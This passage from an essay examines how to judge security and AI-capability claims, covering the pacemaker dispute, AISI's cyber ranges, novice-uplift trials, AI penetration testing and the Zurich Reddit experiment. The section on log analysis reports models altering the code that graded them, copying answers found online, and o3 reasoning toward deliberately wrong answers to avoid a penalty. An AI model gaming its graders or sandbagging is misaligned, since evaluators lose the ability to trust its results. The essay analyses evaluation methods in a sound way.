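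The report left out the technical details needed to repeat the attacks, saying this was to protect patients. This left readers with little beyond descriptions and pictures of error messages. St. Jude called the claims false and misleading. It said that the radio reaches only about seven feet once the device is implanted, and that an attacker would have to stay that close for days to drain the battery.

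Researchers at the University of Michigan then repeated part of the work and got the same error messages without attacking anything. Even a device that is working normally shows these messages when it is on a bench and its wires aren't attached to a heart. The researchers judged the evidence inconclusive but were careful not to call the claims false.

MedSec's test lacked a *control*, the same device in the same set-up without the attack. If the messages appear every time, with or without the attack, they don't change the odds that the device crashed. Assuming the best case for the unseen parts wouldn't have revealed this problem, because it lay in how the researchers interpreted their own measurements.

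Regulators' later findings supported much of what MedSec had said about the devices. In January 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that an attacker who altered a Merlin@home transmitter could use it to send commands to an implant, drain its battery or make it deliver the wrong pacing or shocks. St. Jude released a software update for the transmitter. In August 2017 the FDA announced new firmware for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. A government notice credited MedSec with finding that someone nearby could get past the pacemakers' authentication or run down the battery by sending repeated wake-up commands.

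These findings don't show that the error messages in the original report came from a crash. The Michigan researchers were right about that evidence, and MedSec was right that the devices were vulnerable to attack. St. Jude's point about distance was also fairly sound, since the notice describes an attacker close to the patient. The FDA knew of no patients harmed by an attack and advised patients to keep using the devices.

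### When the objection succeeds

An assessor who is told "you didn't test the real system" can ask whether a barrier could exist that would make her claim false, yet be consistent with everything she has observed and let the system keep working for its ordinary users. If so, the objection defeats the claim as worded. If not, a live test would add nothing to that claim.

Suppose a reviewer of a social network's app reports that anyone can use the sign-up form to find out whether a phone number already has an account. She read the app's code and saw that it shows one screen for a new number and another for a number in use. The network replies that she never tried the live form.

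The most favorable assumption she can make about the network is that it very strictly limits how many numbers one person can enter. The limit has to allow at least one, or nobody could join. She can therefore say that anyone can check a number, but not that anyone can check a million, because that depends on a limit she hasn't seen. The server may also have stopped giving different answers, with the old screens left in the app. She can't rule this out by reading the code, so even the claim about one number needs the condition "if the server still gives both answers".

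A claim that fails in the best case may still be true, because the best case is often unlikely. An assessor who reported only claims that hold in the best case would have left out the message-size attack on Voatz, which the auditors considered a moderate risk. She can report such an attack and name what would block it, as in "This reveals votes unless the app pads its messages," so that the maker has a specific point to answer.

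The maker's reply deserves the same scrutiny. "Our defences prevent this" is credible to outsiders if the maker names the defence, states which version has it and lets somebody independent see the test. Otherwise, the maker is asking readers to accept a claim about a system they can't examine, which is what it accuses the researcher of doing.

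## Controlled experiments: simulated networks and trials with people

Running an attack on a replica tests whether the attack works, which an argument on paper cannot do. The researcher can also repeat it with one thing changed, a control that MedSec's test lacked. She still has to argue that the result would hold outside the replica.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has assessed its own systems both by reading their code and by testing them while they ran. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes two weeks in which AISI staff used several models to look for flaws in a staging version of its research platform, a separate copy with no real data. The models reported more "high" and "critical" flaws when they only read the source code than with any other method. But an experienced engineer found that many of these flaws were less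 serious than the models claimed, or that nobody could exploit them. Some were deliberate choices, and other code already dealt with some of the rest.

Staff also let models attack the copy, starting with an ordinary researcher's access. Some models ran alone, and others had a security researcher approving each action. Both approaches found a five-step route to other users' data, which the engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed. One model found it for less than £150. Reading the code took the most human time, because only the most experienced engineers could sort the reports, although it had looked like the cheapest method. Nobody knows how many flaws were missed by all the methods, so the exercise is better evidence about false alarms than about recall.

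### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known test range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 computers in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether the model could break in from outside.

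According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, that model was the first to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts in May, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10, as AISI reported in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

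Ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate, or even to show that the newer version is better on this range. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would get at least six of their nine successes by chance about 18% of the time. Better evidence of improvement comes from AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The newer version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished it before.

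The failures are harder to interpret. The April version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office computing part of Cooling Tower, so AISI drew no conclusion about its ability to attack industrial equipment. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that a model may stall because it lacks the hacking skill for a step or because it can't keep a long plan going. The number of completed steps doesn't distinguish between these two causes.

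AISI said The Last Ones is easier than many real networks because nobody is defending it, it lacks the usual defensive software, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore claimed only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks on its own once it has access to them. It said it could not be sure whether the model can attack well-defended ones.

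### A hardened range

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a more difficult range with stronger security controls. Its designers didn't deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, after an unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth run.

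Zero Energy simulates a fictional company that does sensitive research. Its network has separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypts or signs internal traffic, and runs software that looks for attacks on individual computers. The models started without login details and had to gain administrator control of the research section. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

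These results go well beyond those for The Last Ones because they show that the models can get past some real protections. But Zero Energy had no security team and no other human or automated response to an attack. AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections because it worked badly in the simulation, and the computers lacked the latest updates.

A wrongly configured router in the range also let the models reach internal services without first taking over the computers exposed to the outside world. The models therefore skipped a stage that AISI had meant to test, so even 23 successes in 23 completed runs are no evidence about it. AISI plans to fix the router and test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

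Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Haigh also notes that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks. It could be harder to break into than those networks and still easier than a well-defended one, and which comparison matters more depends on the network the reader is responsible for.

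### Which way each difference pushes the result

In *When AI leaves the lab*, the UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre warns that tests in synthetic environments give a limited understanding of real-world use. An assessor can often be more specific, because she knows whether a particular difference between the test and real use makes the measured success rate too high or too low.

| Difference between the range and a real attack | Measured success rate |
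|---|---|
| Nobody watches the network or responds | Too high |
| Setting off alarms costs the attacker nothing | Too high |
| The target is known to have a way in | Too high |
| The attack starts inside the network | Too high for an attack from outside |
| Some protections are off, or updates are missing | Too high for a well-maintained network |
| The model's own safeguards are off | Too high for users of the public version |
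| The model has a capped computing budget and basic tools | Too low |
| The model has no human helper and no internet access | Probably too low |
| The network has no employees to trick and no neglected old machines | Probably too low |
| The model recognises that it is in a test | Could be either |

**Missing defenders.** A simulated network without defenders can overstate how often an attack would succeed, because a small chance of detection at each step adds up over a long attack. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attacker at each step, a 32-step attack would escape them about 19% of the time (0.95³²), and a model that finishes 3 in 10 undefended attempts would finish about 6 in 100. The 5% is invented, and a model with a reason to avoid detection might set off fewer alarms. In AISI's exercise on its own platform, a basic commercial alarm system flagged none of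 the models' activity, while a more advanced one recognised some of it, so the size of the error depends on which defenders the simulation leaves out.

**Targets known to be vulnerable.** In *PACEbench*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) criticise tests that make a "presumption of guilt", in which every target contains a flaw. An attacker on a real network first has to find out which computers, if any, are worth attacking. Liu and colleagues tested seven AI models on 17 known flaws, each on its own computer, and then on networks of several computers without telling the models how many flaws the networks contained. Several models exploited one particular flaw when it was on its own computer, but none could exploit it when that computer was part of a larger network.

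The models failed to exploit a flaw in this network that they could exploit when it was presented on its own. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the harmless computers around the target, but they label the network as a type that, by their own definition, contains only vulnerable computers. The models may therefore have failed because there were other real targets around it.

There is also a chance that a real network has no usable way in at all. For a single attempt,

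chance of success = chance that a way in exists × chance that the attacker finds and uses it.

A range with a planted route measures only the second factor, the chance of success when a route exists. If half the companies of a certain kind had such a route, 3 successes in 10 on the range would correspond to 15 in 100 among those companies, before accounting for any other differences between the range and their networks. Zero Energy comes closer to measuring both factors for one network, because even its designers didn't know of a way in.

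Testers limit how many *tokens*, or fragments of text, a model may read and write in one attempt. A model stopped by this limit gets the same score as one that was unable to go on. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that testers should read the record of what the model did as well as its score, partly to tell such cases apart. They cite work in which AI systems kept getting better at hacking tasks with each tenfold increase in their token allowance.

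McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks, including The Last Ones, with token limits far above the usual ones. Higher limits improved results on several sets, and newer models usually made better use of the extra tokens. A fixed limit may therefore hide more of a new model's ability than of an old one's, and make progress look slower than it is. McFadyen and colleagues want testers to publish a curve of success against tokens instead of a single score.

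AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its collection of shorter hacking tasks so that it can compare them over time. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 was fully reliable on five of the six longest tasks, and AISI found that it solved the sixth on every attempt once the limit was removed. The Last Ones has a limit of 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. According to AISI, a run of that length costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, and many attackers could afford more.

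Kirgis and colleagues point out that the cap distorts a measurement of what a model can do in general, but is one of the test conditions, not an error, if the claim is about this model with this budget.

Kirgis and colleagues also collected cases in which the score misrepresented the attempt. Some models found the answers to hacking challenges in online blogs, and some changed the code that marked them. Others had missing or broken tools, or refused the task on safety grounds, and the testers counted these cases as inability. In some evaluations, errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failures. Someone who sees only "passed" or "failed" can't detect these problems.

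A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say in the second *International AI Safety Report* that this has become more common, and warn that developers could miss dangerous abilities as a result. Kirgis and colleagues quote OpenAI's o3 reasoning that it should give wrong answers because scoring too well would bring a penalty. A test could also make a model look more dangerous than it is, if the model attacks more freely because it believes nothing is real.

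### Why the direction matters

Differences between a test and real conditions cast doubt on a success only if they made the test easier, and on a failure only if they made it harder. The token limit therefore doesn't cast doubt on Mythos Preview's three successes, since a larger budget would hardly have made it perform worse. The absence of defenders doesn't explain its seven failures, because it made the test easier.

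A tester who wants to show that a model can do something should therefore make the test at least as hard as the real task. If she wants to show that it can't, she should use the best-case method from the Voatz dispute and make the test easier than the real task, with a large budget, good tools and no defenders.

Every model tested in PACEbench scored zero against three up-to-date firewalls, and Liu and colleagues concluded that the models of the time did not pose a general threat. That conclusion was too strong even for 2025, because the test's limits could have caused the failures. Each model had at most five attempts of 150 steps, and the models tested included small, cheap ones such as GPT-5-mini. Much more capable models have since appeared, as the Zero Energy results show.

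The Last Ones has no defenders, which makes the attack easier, and limits the attacker's budget, which makes it harder. We can't assume these effects cancel out without knowing their sizes, so we can't treat its 3 in 10 result as a fair estimate for a defended company facing an attacker with more money.

### A laboratory trial with novices

A range tests what a model can do alone. To find out how much it helps a person, researchers need to compare people who have the model with people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of this kind, which tested whether language models help beginners with work that could be misused to make a virus.

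The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. All participants first had a four-hour lesson in using such models. They then worked alone on five tasks in a fully equipped laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The staff who marked the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

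Hong and colleagues announced in advance that their main measure would be how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people with language models completed them (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). A difference of one person is no evidence that the models hindered people, nor is it good evidence that they had no effect.

The reason is that so few people finished. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming completion rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. The experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed were also too optimistic, at 27% and 12%. At the internet group's actual completion rate, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

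Other measurements suggested a modest benefit. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. On the core task that most people completed, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The group with models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

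Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that a novice with language models is about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as a novice without them, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may have somewhat reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. Multiplying 1.4 by itself for each task in a sequence would be a mistake, because the same analysis gave 1.32 for the whole core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

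The comparison between the groups is more trustworthy than the completion rates of 5.2% and 6.6%, because the study's artificial conditions applied to both groups and so distort the difference less. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them, which made it easier than a real project. But participants couldn't study at home or ask another person for help, which made it harder. Neither percentage is an estimate of how many novices could complete such a project outside the study.

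### High test scores, few finished projects

Leading language models have outperformed experts on several written biology tests, including tests of planning and troubleshooting laboratory work. Hong and colleagues chose the models for their trial by such scores, including results on the Virology Capabilities Test. The trial's results seem to conflict with these scores.

The written test and the trial measured different things. In a written test, an expert has already worked out what to ask and phrased it in technical language, so the model only has to answer. In the trial, a novice had to work out what she needed to know, put it into words, notice if the answer was wrong, and then physically carry it out. The model could help directly with only some of these steps.

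Suppose a model gives a usable answer to 90% of well-phrased questions, and a web search does so for 60%. If a novice phrases her question well half the time and can carry out a usable answer 40% of the time, she succeeds in 18% of cases with the model (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4) and 12% with the web search. The gap of 30 percentage points on the written test shrinks to 6 in the laboratory, which a trial with about 75 people in each group would usually miss. These figures are invented, but they show how a model can be far better at answering questions and still make little visible difference in a trial.

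Some of what Hong and colleagues saw fits this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source, perhaps because video shows a manual skill better than text does. Of the people who had language models, 40% never uploaded a picture of their work. But those who used the models more did no better on the task that most people completed, so a lack of use can't fully explain the results. In one task the models often gave wrong answers, and the written tests may not have covered what that task required.

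The trial also dates from the summer of 2025. Most of the models were from the generation of OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 was available only in the second half. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, because both the models and people's skill in using them will improve.

### How fast a trial goes out of date

In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues gave 157 people hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, and let half of them use AI models. The models made no statistically significant difference to most results, and almost nobody finished the harder challenges with or without them. On the easiest challenge, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical skills. Half of the participants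 with AI said that it had refused at least one request, so these figures partly reflect the models' safeguards.

Four weeks after that study came out, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) published a retest, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. They gave the same challenges to two 2026 models running in Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands itself. The models solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

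The trial may still have been right about the chatbots of 2025. Its participants had to turn a chatbot's advice into commands, whereas Claude Code needs little from its user beyond a request. Measuring how well people do the difficult part loses most of its value once they no longer have to do it. Laboratory work still requires someone to do the manual part, so the retest is weak evidence that Hong and colleagues' result has gone out of date in the same way.

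Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges. That is plausible, but they ran the models themselves and tested no novices. In one case, a model saved time and money by using what an earlier model had left on the target. They present this as a finding about real attacks on badly repaired systems, but it also means that at least one run started from an easier position than the participants had.

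### From a result to a claim

The wording of a claim should change with the design of the experiment and with its result.

| Result | A claim that it supports |
|---|---|
| A model sometimes finishes an undefended range | "Given access to a network like this one, with nobody defending it, the model can take it over without human help." |
| A model never finishes a range | "The model did not succeed in this many attempts with this budget and these tools." |
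| A model always finishes a hardened range that nobody monitors | "These protections, set up in this way, do not stop the model if nobody responds." |
| A trial finds a clear difference between groups | "For people like these, on these tasks, access to these models raised the success rate by about this much." |
| A trial finds no clear difference | "The data are compatible with any effect inside this interval." |

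The last row is the one that people most often get wrong, by turning "no significant difference" into "no difference".

The evaluator of the fake-account tool could run both kinds of experiment. She could build a replica of the sign-up service with every check the social network has described, and count how many accounts the tool opens. If the tool fails with generous settings and no staff watching, she has a good argument that this version would also fail on the real network, provided the real checks are at least as strict.

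She could also recruit people with no experience of running fake accounts, give half of them the tool, and compare how many accounts each group opens on the replica in a day. That would measure how much the tool helps beginners, even if the replica were somewhat too easy for both groups.

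## Live tests and records of real attacks

A replica of the sign-up service contains only the checks that the evaluator knows about. On the real network, she would also encounter checks the company never described, at the settings it actually uses. Researchers have sometimes tested real systems, either with the owner's permission or by keeping the test too small to hurt anyone.

### Test posts on eight social networks

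Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Bot Policies*, ran a live test close to the one the evaluator of the fake-account tool would like to run. They read eight platforms' rules on bots and AI-generated content, then tested whether the platforms enforced them. They opened accounts by hand and used a program to log in and post material from OpenAI's models, in most cases just the word "test". They checked the posts regularly from 10 June to 31 July 2024.

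| Platform | Written rule | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| X | Programs may post only through the official interface for them | The bot broke the rule, and X took no action |
| LinkedIn | No bots or other automated access | The bot posted at the first attempt |
| Mastodon | Bots must identify themselves, and users must disclose AI content | The bot did neither, and moderators took no action |
| TikTok | Users must label realistic AI-generated scenes | TikTok often asked for proof that the user was human, but left the unlabelled video alone |
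| Facebook | Meta may restrict or disable accounts that scripts operate | Three suspensions, then a fourth attempt that lasted |
| Instagram | As for Facebook | Three suspensions, then a fourth account that lasted |
| Threads | As for Facebook | Access ended with each Instagram suspension. The fourth account had to confirm a phone number once, and lasted |
| Reddit | Each community sets most of its own rules | The bot posted in a private community that the researchers had created, and broke no rule |

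Meta suspended the bots six times and X never did, although both companies threaten to shut down accounts like these. Someone who had read only the rules would have expected much the same from both.

Meta detected the bots several times and Reddit had no violation to detect, so the paper's abstract goes too far in saying that all the platforms failed to detect and prevent them. If the attempts were alike, one lasting account in four attempts is compatible with a true survival rate anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. They may not have been, since Radivojevic and colleagues suspect that their own testing routine set off the suspensions.

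The study bears on the fourth of the six claims that make up "it would work", getting past the defences in place, for one harmless account at a time. For ethical and legal reasons, the bots never contacted other users, so there was no effect to measure and nobody had a reason to report them. Radivojevic and colleagues also acknowledge that the word "test" looks the same whoever wrote it, so they couldn't check whether the platforms recognise AI-generated text.

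They write that repeating the sign-up by hand about a hundred times would be trivial. They didn't try it, and I doubt that this follows from one sign-up, because a hundred accounts opened by one person give the company a pattern to find that a single account doesn't.

### The Washington, D.C. voting trial

In 2010 the city of Washington, D.C. planned to let overseas voters return their ballots through a website. It held a mock election first and invited anyone to attack the system. In *Attacking the Washington, D.C. Internet Voting System*, Wolchok, Wustrow and colleagues (2012) describe how their University of Michigan team took almost complete control of the election server within 48 hours. They changed every vote and could work out how nearly everyone had voted. The city dropped its plan to accept ballots online in that November's election.

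The code was public, and the team found the flaw they used after reading it for a few hours. A design reviewer could have found it too. But much of what they discovered next was in neither the code nor the published network diagram:

- A device for managing the network equipment still had the password printed in its manual.
- Cameras in the server room needed no password, so the team could watch the staff and the security guard.
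- Someone had left a 937-page file on the voting server with the real login details of every registered voter for the actual election, which was days away.
- Strangers on the internet, with no apparent interest in the election, were trying to guess the same device's passwords. The team blocked them to protect the trial.

The trial also tested whether officials would notice an attack. The team changed the last voting page so that it played the University of Michigan's fight song. Officials shut the system down about 36 hours later, apparently because somebody on a mailing list had asked what the tune was. They later said that they had found no trace of the attack in their intrusion-detection logs and had noticed it only because of the song. The design documents listed an intrusion-detection device, and a reader could easily have counted it as a working defence.

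If nobody had broken in, the city might have taken the trial as proof that the system was safe. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Hacking Trial Breaks D.C. Internet Voting System*, said this was his main worry about such contests. His worry seems justified, because the server's logs recorded only a handful of attempts by other testers, all simple. The city had announced the final start date three days in advance and left it unclear what legal protection testers would have. Verified Voting's *The Meaning of Alex Halderman's Successful Attack* adds that the team could not legally use most kinds of attack, even in the trial.

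Suppose the city had thought it 80% likely that the system had a serious flaw, and that the testers who turned up had a 50% chance of finding the flaw if it existed. If they found nothing, the probability of a flaw would fall only to 67% (0.4 ÷ 0.6). If they had a 95% chance of finding it, the probability would fall to 17%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a report of a test that found nothing should say who looked and for how long.

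Wolchok and colleagues argue that nobody needed the trial to know that the system was likely to be weak. In 2004 other researchers had reviewed the design of SERVE, a similar project for overseas voters, and recommended shutting it down without attacking it. The design was enough to show that one small mistake could give an attacker control of the election, but someone had to examine this system's code and set-up to show that the mistake had been made. Officials had gone ahead despite the general argument, and they gave up online ballot return after the break-in.

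### AI agents and professionals on a university network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, had permission to test a university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 computers and other devices. They paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to look for flaws and gave the same task to several AI agents. One was their own system, ARTEMIS, which divides the work among many copies of a language model and checks their findings before submitting them.

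Each valid flaw earned points for how hard it was to find and exploit and for how much damage it could do. The better of two versions of ARTEMIS submitted 11 findings, of which 9 were valid, and scored higher than nine of the ten professionals. Lin and colleagues devised the scoring themselves, but the result doesn't depend much on it. That version ranks second if findings are scored by damage alone, and third if they are scored by difficulty alone or if only the number of valid findings counts.

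ARTEMIS and CyAgent, a simpler agent, differed far less on a benchmark than on the university network. On Cybench, a collection of hacking puzzles, the model GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the tasks inside ARTEMIS and 45.9% inside CyAgent. Lin and colleagues attribute that gap to chance. On the university network, GPT-5 scored 53.2 points inside ARTEMIS, ahead of half the professionals, and 19.4 inside CyAgent, behind all of them. The researchers think ARTEMIS adds planning and persistence, not knowledge, and a puzzle on a single computer requires little planning. Each combination of model and agent ran only once on the network, so chance may also explain part of the larger gap.

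The age and variety of the equipment also affected the results, in ways that a tidy replica might have hidden. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a remote-control system. ARTEMIS struggled to use the system's graphical interface, and it reported only minor faults there before moving on. But both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server. The professionals' browsers would not open the server's outdated web page, so none of them broke in.

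In a follow-up, Lin and colleagues chose four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and gave it hints of varying strength. ARTEMIS found each flaw at least once. They concluded that it had more trouble recognising where a flaw might be than exploiting it. Its failure to find these flaws on the network is therefore weak evidence that it was incapable of exploiting them, particularly if an attacker has someone to tell it where to look.

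### Government code and a government cloud

The UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre ran weekly sessions in 2026 where teams used frontier models to look for flaws in the government's public code. Over a month, nine organisations reported 407 findings and spent £13,000 on the models, or about £32 per finding. The models read code that was in real use but did not attack the services that run it, so this was a large-scale design review, though the centre presents it as a test outside the laboratory.

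The teams could at least compare the findings with how the services ran. Other safeguards already protected against some of the flaws, so not all 407 findings gave attackers a way in. One agent downgraded its own finding after it established that a backup mechanism was in place. Some findings were still serious, including one that would have let an outsider run code in the automated system behind a key digital service and perhaps steal the passwords and access keys stored there. The centre says that departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and that it found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407. By October 2026, two government pilots had helped to find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

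AISI's exercise on a copy of its own cloud platform was closer to a live test, because the copy had exactly the same defences and alarms as the original. AISI says the findings applied equally to both. However, the alarm results may apply less well to the original, because the copy had no ordinary users. Their activity could have hidden the models' actions, or one of them might have noticed something odd and reported it. The whole project cost less than £1,000 in model usage.

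### What a live test leaves out

The university's IT staff knew about the test and manually approved actions they would normally have blocked, which Lin and colleagues list as a limitation. The test therefore shows which flaws the network had and who could find them, but not whether an attacker could have exploited them without being stopped. The comparison between ARTEMIS and the professionals is more reliable, because both had the same permission. But ARTEMIS sometimes ran eight agents at once, and if that sets off more alarms than one careful person does, defenders in a real attack would have stopped it sooner.

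The professionals had up to ten hours of active work, while most such tests last one or two weeks. The rules also barred them from tricking staff or users, which real attackers often do. Both restrictions made their measured success too low, but the IT staff's co-operation made it too high.

A live test measures a system on one date and in one configuration. Radivojevic and colleagues' findings about X apply to the checks X was running in the summer of 2024. A test can also change the system it measures. The university repaired every reported flaw before Lin and colleagues published, so anyone who repeated the test on the same network would get a different result.

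A short live test doesn't show whether an attack keeps working after the defenders respond. The voting trial ended soon after officials noticed the break-in, so the Michigan team never had to get back into a repaired system. The operator of a fake-account tool has to get past many such repairs. To measure that, a tester would have to keep attacking for months while the company changed its defences, and few companies would agree to it.

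### The law, the terms of service and the bystanders

Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes unauthorised access an offence even if it is well meant and does no damage. Raywood (2019) explains in *Computer Misuse Act Conundrums* that a person commits the offence by making a computer do something with the intention of getting access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The security company NCC Group told Raywood that lawyers thought prosecution was unlikely, but that as a listed company it could not break the law.

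The government has promised to change this. Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* reports that the 2026 King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, included the reform in a wider security bill. The government says the bill will help security professionals, but researchers have to follow the current Act until a new one is in force.

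Other countries already offer security researchers some legal protection. According to Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026), the CyberUp Campaign, which wants the British law changed, lists Australia, Belgium, France, Germany, Hong Kong, Malta, Portugal and the United States. These protections differ in strength. The American one rests largely on a 2022 Justice Department policy of not prosecuting good-faith research, which doesn't stop a company from suing. Portugal changed its law in 2025 so that researchers escape punishment if they act only to find vulnerabilities, report them immediately, do no harm, and delete any data within ten days of the fix.

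Even the Portuguese law may not help the evaluator of the fake-account tool, because testing how many accounts a program can open through the ordinary sign-up form may not count as looking for a vulnerability. She would also be breaking the network's terms of service, as Radivojevic and colleagues did on X. The network can close her accounts for that, and it may sue.

The owner's permission removes most of the legal risk but not the risk to other people. Scanning a large network can slow services its users depend on, and an exploit can destroy or expose their data. Lin and colleagues had someone watch every AI agent throughout its run, ready to stop it, while a member of the IT department watched the network. Testers can also exceed their permission without knowing it. In Washington, the Michigan team took over routers and switches that officials later told them had never been part of the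 trial. The city was about to install the equipment in its main network.

### The Reddit experiment

The success of an influence operation depends on its effect on people, who are the hardest part of a system to test ethically. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-generated comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit community where members invite others to change their opinions, to find out whether the comments changed people's minds. Nobody there knew about the experiment, and the community's rules forbade undisclosed AI-generated comments.

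The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. Some claimed false identities, including those of a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor, and some tailored their arguments to personal details that a model had inferred from the other person's earlier posts. The researchers told the moderators about this only afterwards, and the moderators informed the community in April 2025.

The researchers argued that telling people would have spoiled the experiment and that the question mattered enough to justify the deception. They said they had read every comment before posting it, to keep out harmful ones. People who know they are debating a machine may indeed respond differently, but that doesn't show that the researchers were entitled to proceed without consent. The university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice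 was not binding. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong, and the researchers decided not to publish.

As a result, the experiment harmed its subjects' trust and left little usable evidence. A draft that never went through peer review reported that the AI comments changed minds three to six times as often as human ones. Members of r/changemyview also go there to be persuaded, so the figure would be a poor guide to other audiences. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied the same question without experimenting on the community, by having models answer copies of its old discussions. That method cannot show how people react in a live conversation, but the people who judge the answers can agree to take part.

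To avoid affecting anyone, Radivojevic and colleagues posted the word "test" with no audience, so they learned nothing about persuasion. The Zurich team measured persuasion by deceiving the people they studied. An evaluator who wants to measure persuasion without deception can recruit volunteers, but then has to argue that the results would hold for people who did not volunteer.

### PromptLock, a prototype mistaken for a threat

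Records of real attacks avoid the ethical problem, because the attackers have already acted. The records can also show whether an attack had its intended effect and kept working against people who fought back. But somebody first has to establish that an attack took place.

In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Ransomware is malware that locks a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. PromptLock used a language model to write parts of its own code as it ran. ESET had found samples on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files so that many antivirus programs can scan them. ESET knew of no victims and said the program looked like a prototype or unfinished work, which many headlines left out.

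Within days, researchers at New York University recognised the program as theirs. They had written it to study whether a language model could carry out a ransomware attack, and had uploaded it to VirusTotal during testing. They said it would not work outside their laboratory. ESET updated its announcement and pointed out that it had correctly described the program as a prototype.

A file on VirusTotal shows that somebody wrote a program and that somebody uploaded it. The uploader may be a criminal, a victim or a student. If the program starts, that establishes the first two of the six claims, that it can be built and that it runs. To call it a threat in use, an analyst needs to find a victim, a ransom demand or traces of the program on a computer that its author didn't own. The New York researchers' experiments are still evidence that criminals could build something similar. But they were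 laboratory experiments, so counting PromptLock as an attack would have added a false case to the record.

### The Breakout Scale

Even after confirming that an influence operation is real, analysts have to judge how much it mattered. Ben Nimmo, whose ten-phase description of online operations appeared earlier, proposed the Breakout Scale in a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, an American research institute. The scale rates an operation by how far its messages travel.

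| Category | How far the operation has reached |
|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, within the community where it began |
| 2 | New communities on one platform, or several platforms without spreading on any of them |
| 3 | New communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media, which repeat its claims |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people, who amplify it |
| 6 | A change of policy or other concrete action, or a call for violence |

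Technique does not affect the rating. A thousand convincing AI-generated personas that talk only to each other on one platform are in category 1, and a crude forgery that a minister repeats on television is in category 5. In May 2024 OpenAI, where Nimmo was by then an investigator, described five operations that had used its models, including Spamouflage, and placed none above category 2. OpenAI had an interest in low ratings and could rate only the operations it had caught. But the ratings are based on evidence that outsiders can also look for, such as posts and news reports.

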